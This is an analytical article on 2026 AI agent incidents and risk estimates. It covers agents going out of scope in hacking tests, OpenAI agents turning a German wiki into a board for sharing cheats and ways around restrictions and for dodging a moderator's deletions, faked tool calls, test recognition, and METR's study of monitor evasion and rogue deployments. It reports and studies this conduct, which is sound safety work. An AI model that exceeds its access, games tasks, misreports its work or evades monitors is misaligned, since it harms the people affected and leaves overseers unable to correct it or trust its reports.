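The search missed the early Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had used an AI agent to search the records, but the agent overlooked a set of tests that had also been online. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

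It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The two searches found almost the same runs, but Anthropic divided the number of incidents by far more transcripts the second time.

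| Search or test | Runs examined | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July search | About 141,000 hacking tests that might have been online | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million transcripts, including training runs | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 | 43 hacking tests with open internet access | 9 | 1 in 5 |

AISI counted any out-of-scope action, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to outside systems, which explains some of the gap. More of it is probably because AISI's agents had more opportunity to act out of scope. AISI gave them all internet access, and some had a task that seemed unsolvable.

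To calculate a rate for ordinary use, Anthropic would have to count the oversteps in customers' sessions and divide by the number of sessions in which an overstep was possible. The July figure could be far too high as an estimate of that rate, because those models were instructed to attack something and ran without cyber classifiers. It could also be too low, because many customers give their agents working passwords from the start. A search for attacks on outsiders might miss an agent that misuses one of these passwords inside its own company, as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

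The seven runs are also not independent, because all of them came from one testing partner's exercises and four came from the same exercise. A different company name in that exercise might have removed more than half of the total.

The wider search could also have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search. Claude may also be a poor reviewer of the cases that matter most, since Mythos 5's talk of simulations had misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

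Small counts can also depend on luck. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in only one run at AISI, when it used a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public. It also opened accounts of its own, so it might have gone out of scope even without the token.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents is more useful for judging how serious the known cases are. METR scores each incident for overreach and for deception, which covers anything the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stayed within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it got around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resisted people who were actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

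Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's system card, so it was probably ranking some of its own conduct.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies applied it.

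Agents have since come closer to making those records unreliable. Cotra (2026), one of METR's two investigators of the attack, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the investigators' transcripts contained a faked tool call, in which an agent pretended to run one command while running another in the background. These fake calls were only small tests, but people would read the same transcripts, and more extensive faking might have been harder to detect.

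The catalogue is a poor guide to how often incidents happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. The difference between the two companies probably reflects how much each publishes at least as much as how its models behave.

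One incident can also involve thousands of actions. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in the July attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A catalogue could reasonably list the attack as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or several break-ins.

### The German wiki

Public counts include only misconduct that somebody has noticed and reported. In late August 2026, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found that agents had turned DseWiki, an obscure German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

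TechSpot reports that the researchers' dataset contains 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, made under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since an agent can use several names or share one. The researchers believe the agents were doing timed web-research tasks, for which they were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. The wiki accepted changes through a type of request that normally only retrieves a page, so a restriction meant to keep the agents from writing evidently did not cover those requests.

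The agents shared ways to cheat on their tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through their names, the server logs and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the link the day after the story appeared. OpenAI disputed a claim by Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London that the agents had also tried to hack the site.

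Olejnik's broader point, that nobody had told these agents to attack anything, is harder to dismiss. Companies have often explained agents' misconduct as a by-product of security tests in which somebody told the model to attack something. These agents' conduct was much milder than the Hugging Face attack, but it suggests that agents can together exceed their access while doing fairly ordinary research.

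Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports the company's explanation that it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which it disclosed promptly, but the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described. The company added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it falls short of a conventional breach.

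The distinction makes some sense for a security team, which has to decide whom to warn. It is unhelpful for estimating how often agents misbehave, because it left thousands of unauthorised edits out of the public record until outsiders found them. A week later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered.

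On 16 September, OpenAI announced a process for tracking and disclosing such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. METR had already asked companies to go further by logging incidents systematically and letting independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Painter (2026), METR's president, said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that it is critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

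### Sandbox tests and models that recognise them

Testers can avoid the reporting problem by deciding in advance which runs to count. The newest results look much better than the summer's. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article adds that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which in Anthropic's view makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

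A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise leaves the sandbox exactly as often as Mythos 5 did. It would score 3.1% if the share of scenarios it recognised were

1 − 3.1 / 39 ≈ 0.92

In that case, the whole improvement would disappear outside tests. If it recognised only half of the scenarios, its rate in the other half would be about 6%, still far better than Mythos 5's. The 3.1% figure alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases is true.

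Counting how often a model says it suspects a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or mention the possibility without changing what it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 recognised Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise as a simulation, and they might have held back if they had thought real people were involved. A test result could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and testers would need to know whether the model thought the situation was real to correct for this.

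Companies still have to make decisions using such tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

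The decision shows that alignment tests can delay a product, at least when the results are bad enough. A bad result is probably more trustworthy than a good one, because a model that detects a test usually has more reason to behave well than badly. But shelving a release keeps a model from the public, not necessarily from the company's own staff, and the most thorough outside assessment so far covered agents that AI companies were using internally.

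### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR carried out that assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published it in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how the company used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and whether they could stop the company from shutting it down.

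**Motive.** METR found that the agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks, and on one programming task Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80% of attempts. METR did not assume that the agents wanted power, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains how cheating could lead to a rogue deployment. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a password for an older AI model that the task required, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only the output, so it found a free model online and used that instead. An agent that needed more computing power to finish a task might take it in a similar way.

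How often models cheat depends heavily on how hard the task is. Companies generally report much less cheating than METR found, because the high rates appear when a task is very difficult or impossible. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model.

METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The main motive it found was a strong drive to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. 80,000 Hours therefore goes further than the evidence when it also describes the deployments as a way for models to pursue "their own independent goals".

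**Opportunity.** David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude. Agents there often inherited an employee's permissions, and the system for monitoring agents did not cover some of the computing jobs they could start. Rein could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. He suspected that the monitoring system had roughly five to 20 basic flaws that agents could find. Anthropic fixed one of the problems within a day of his finding it.

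Even so, he estimated that a malicious Claude would be caught within days or, at most, weeks. The monitors might miss any one action, but a useful rogue deployment would need many. METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. The companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so agents would have had to do most of their plotting where a monitor could read it.

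The model weights were the best-protected target. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them, so an agent using one employee's account would have needed to persuade a second person to approve it.

**Means.** The agents could take about as much computing power as the employee they were working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models were hardly better than chance at telling them apart. Agents sometimes disguised suspicious commands with a common encoding that the monitors could read just as easily, which made the commands stand out more. In a separate test, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could,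 and it made nothing in any of four runs.

METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that agents could not have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The arrangement gave the companies some influence over what the public learned. Any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and they could redact such information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier agreements. Even so, the report is better evidence that the weaknesses it describes existed than that it describes all the important ones.

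The bigger limitation now is the assessment's age. METR finished it months before the Hugging Face attack, and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a new one by early December.

Later events are relevant to each part of METR's reasoning. The Zero Energy result suggests that agents' hacking skills have improved a great deal. Agents may also have had more opportunity than monitoring systems alone would suggest, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the July attack and did not stop it. The agents had apparently improved less at secrecy, although they had little reason to hide from people.

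### Why estimates of the risk differ

In its August report, Anthropic argues that the present risk is low. It says that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. If it is wrong about some of this, it expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

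Layers reduce risk dramatically when they fail independently. If three safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in 1,000. But suppose there were also a 2% chance of some shared weakness that defeated all of them at once. The total risk would be

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about one in 48. These numbers are invented, but shared weaknesses are a real concern. A model that recognised tests could pass an alignment assessment and also hide what it was capable of. Mythos 5's biased reasoning both contributed to its misconduct and persuaded a monitor that the misconduct was harmless.

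In September, Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. This weakens the part of its argument that relies on those checks, although the misconduct stayed within the assigned exercises and was far from the catastrophe that the report covers. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, sounded more concerned than a low rating might suggest. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as writing that no lab had a robust solution and that the right response was to act as if the attack had happened to Anthropic.

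METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the review covers the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research, it only indirectly supports Anthropic's claims about misalignment.

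Cotra takes a much graver view. Six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking involved one agent altering a test or looking up an answer. Compared with that, the Hugging Face attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% refers to how far agents have come, not to the probability of a takeover. She worries that another jump of the same size in agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness would motivate them to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. In late August, she expected that the leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months.

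She thinks it could plausibly grow into a takeover from there. The agents could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control as staff handed over more of their work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

Cotra has seen far more of the evidence than most commentators, and several aspects of the attack surprised her and made it look worse. However, her forecast depends on steps that the attack did not include. The agents took extreme measures to pass a test, and it is unclear whether anything would have motivated them to continue after their tasks ended. She concedes that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they could easily have been sneaky if they had focused on human investigators. "Easily" may be too strong, since METR found in the spring that stealth was one of agents' main weaknesses.

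The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that public evidence can't rule out that agents set up a lasting deployment in those systems or copied out their own weights. Patel doubts that they did, and nothing published suggests it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which predates the 2026 incidents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in general terms against such scenarios. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering practices could have entirely prevented the July attack. She also says talk of autonomous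 models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

The incidents support much of this argument. An access token with narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS's database, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because companies with strong security teams and strong reasons to be careful still left these gaps. An agent that has to send email or update a live website also can't be completely disconnected the way a hacking exercise can.

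AISI is instead cautious because its test conditions differ from real use. The risk could be smaller than it appears because the Zero Energy test had no security team, but it could also be larger because some models can recognise tests.

| View | Premise it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: low risk | Its tests would reveal severe misalignment, and its safeguards would not all fail together | Severe misconduct in ordinary use that both its tests and its monitors had missed |
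| Cotra: more than halfway to a takeover | Agents that cooperate to fool a scorer will soon have reason to hide from people, and the skill to do so | More capable agents that still can't keep a deployment hidden in early 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary control is enough | People can keep control of more capable systems without drastic measures | Agents that repeatedly defeat careful, well-run controls |
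| AISI: caution about test results | Behaviour in tests may differ greatly from behaviour in real use | Similar rates in tests and in monitored real use |

Anthropic and Cotra disagree partly because Anthropic was rating the models it had in the summer, while Cotra was mostly forecasting what their successors would do. The low rating seems reasonable for the summer's models, since agents were poor at staying hidden when METR last tested them. It is weaker evidence about December's models, which are better at breaking into networks and which nobody outside the companies has assessed in the same way.
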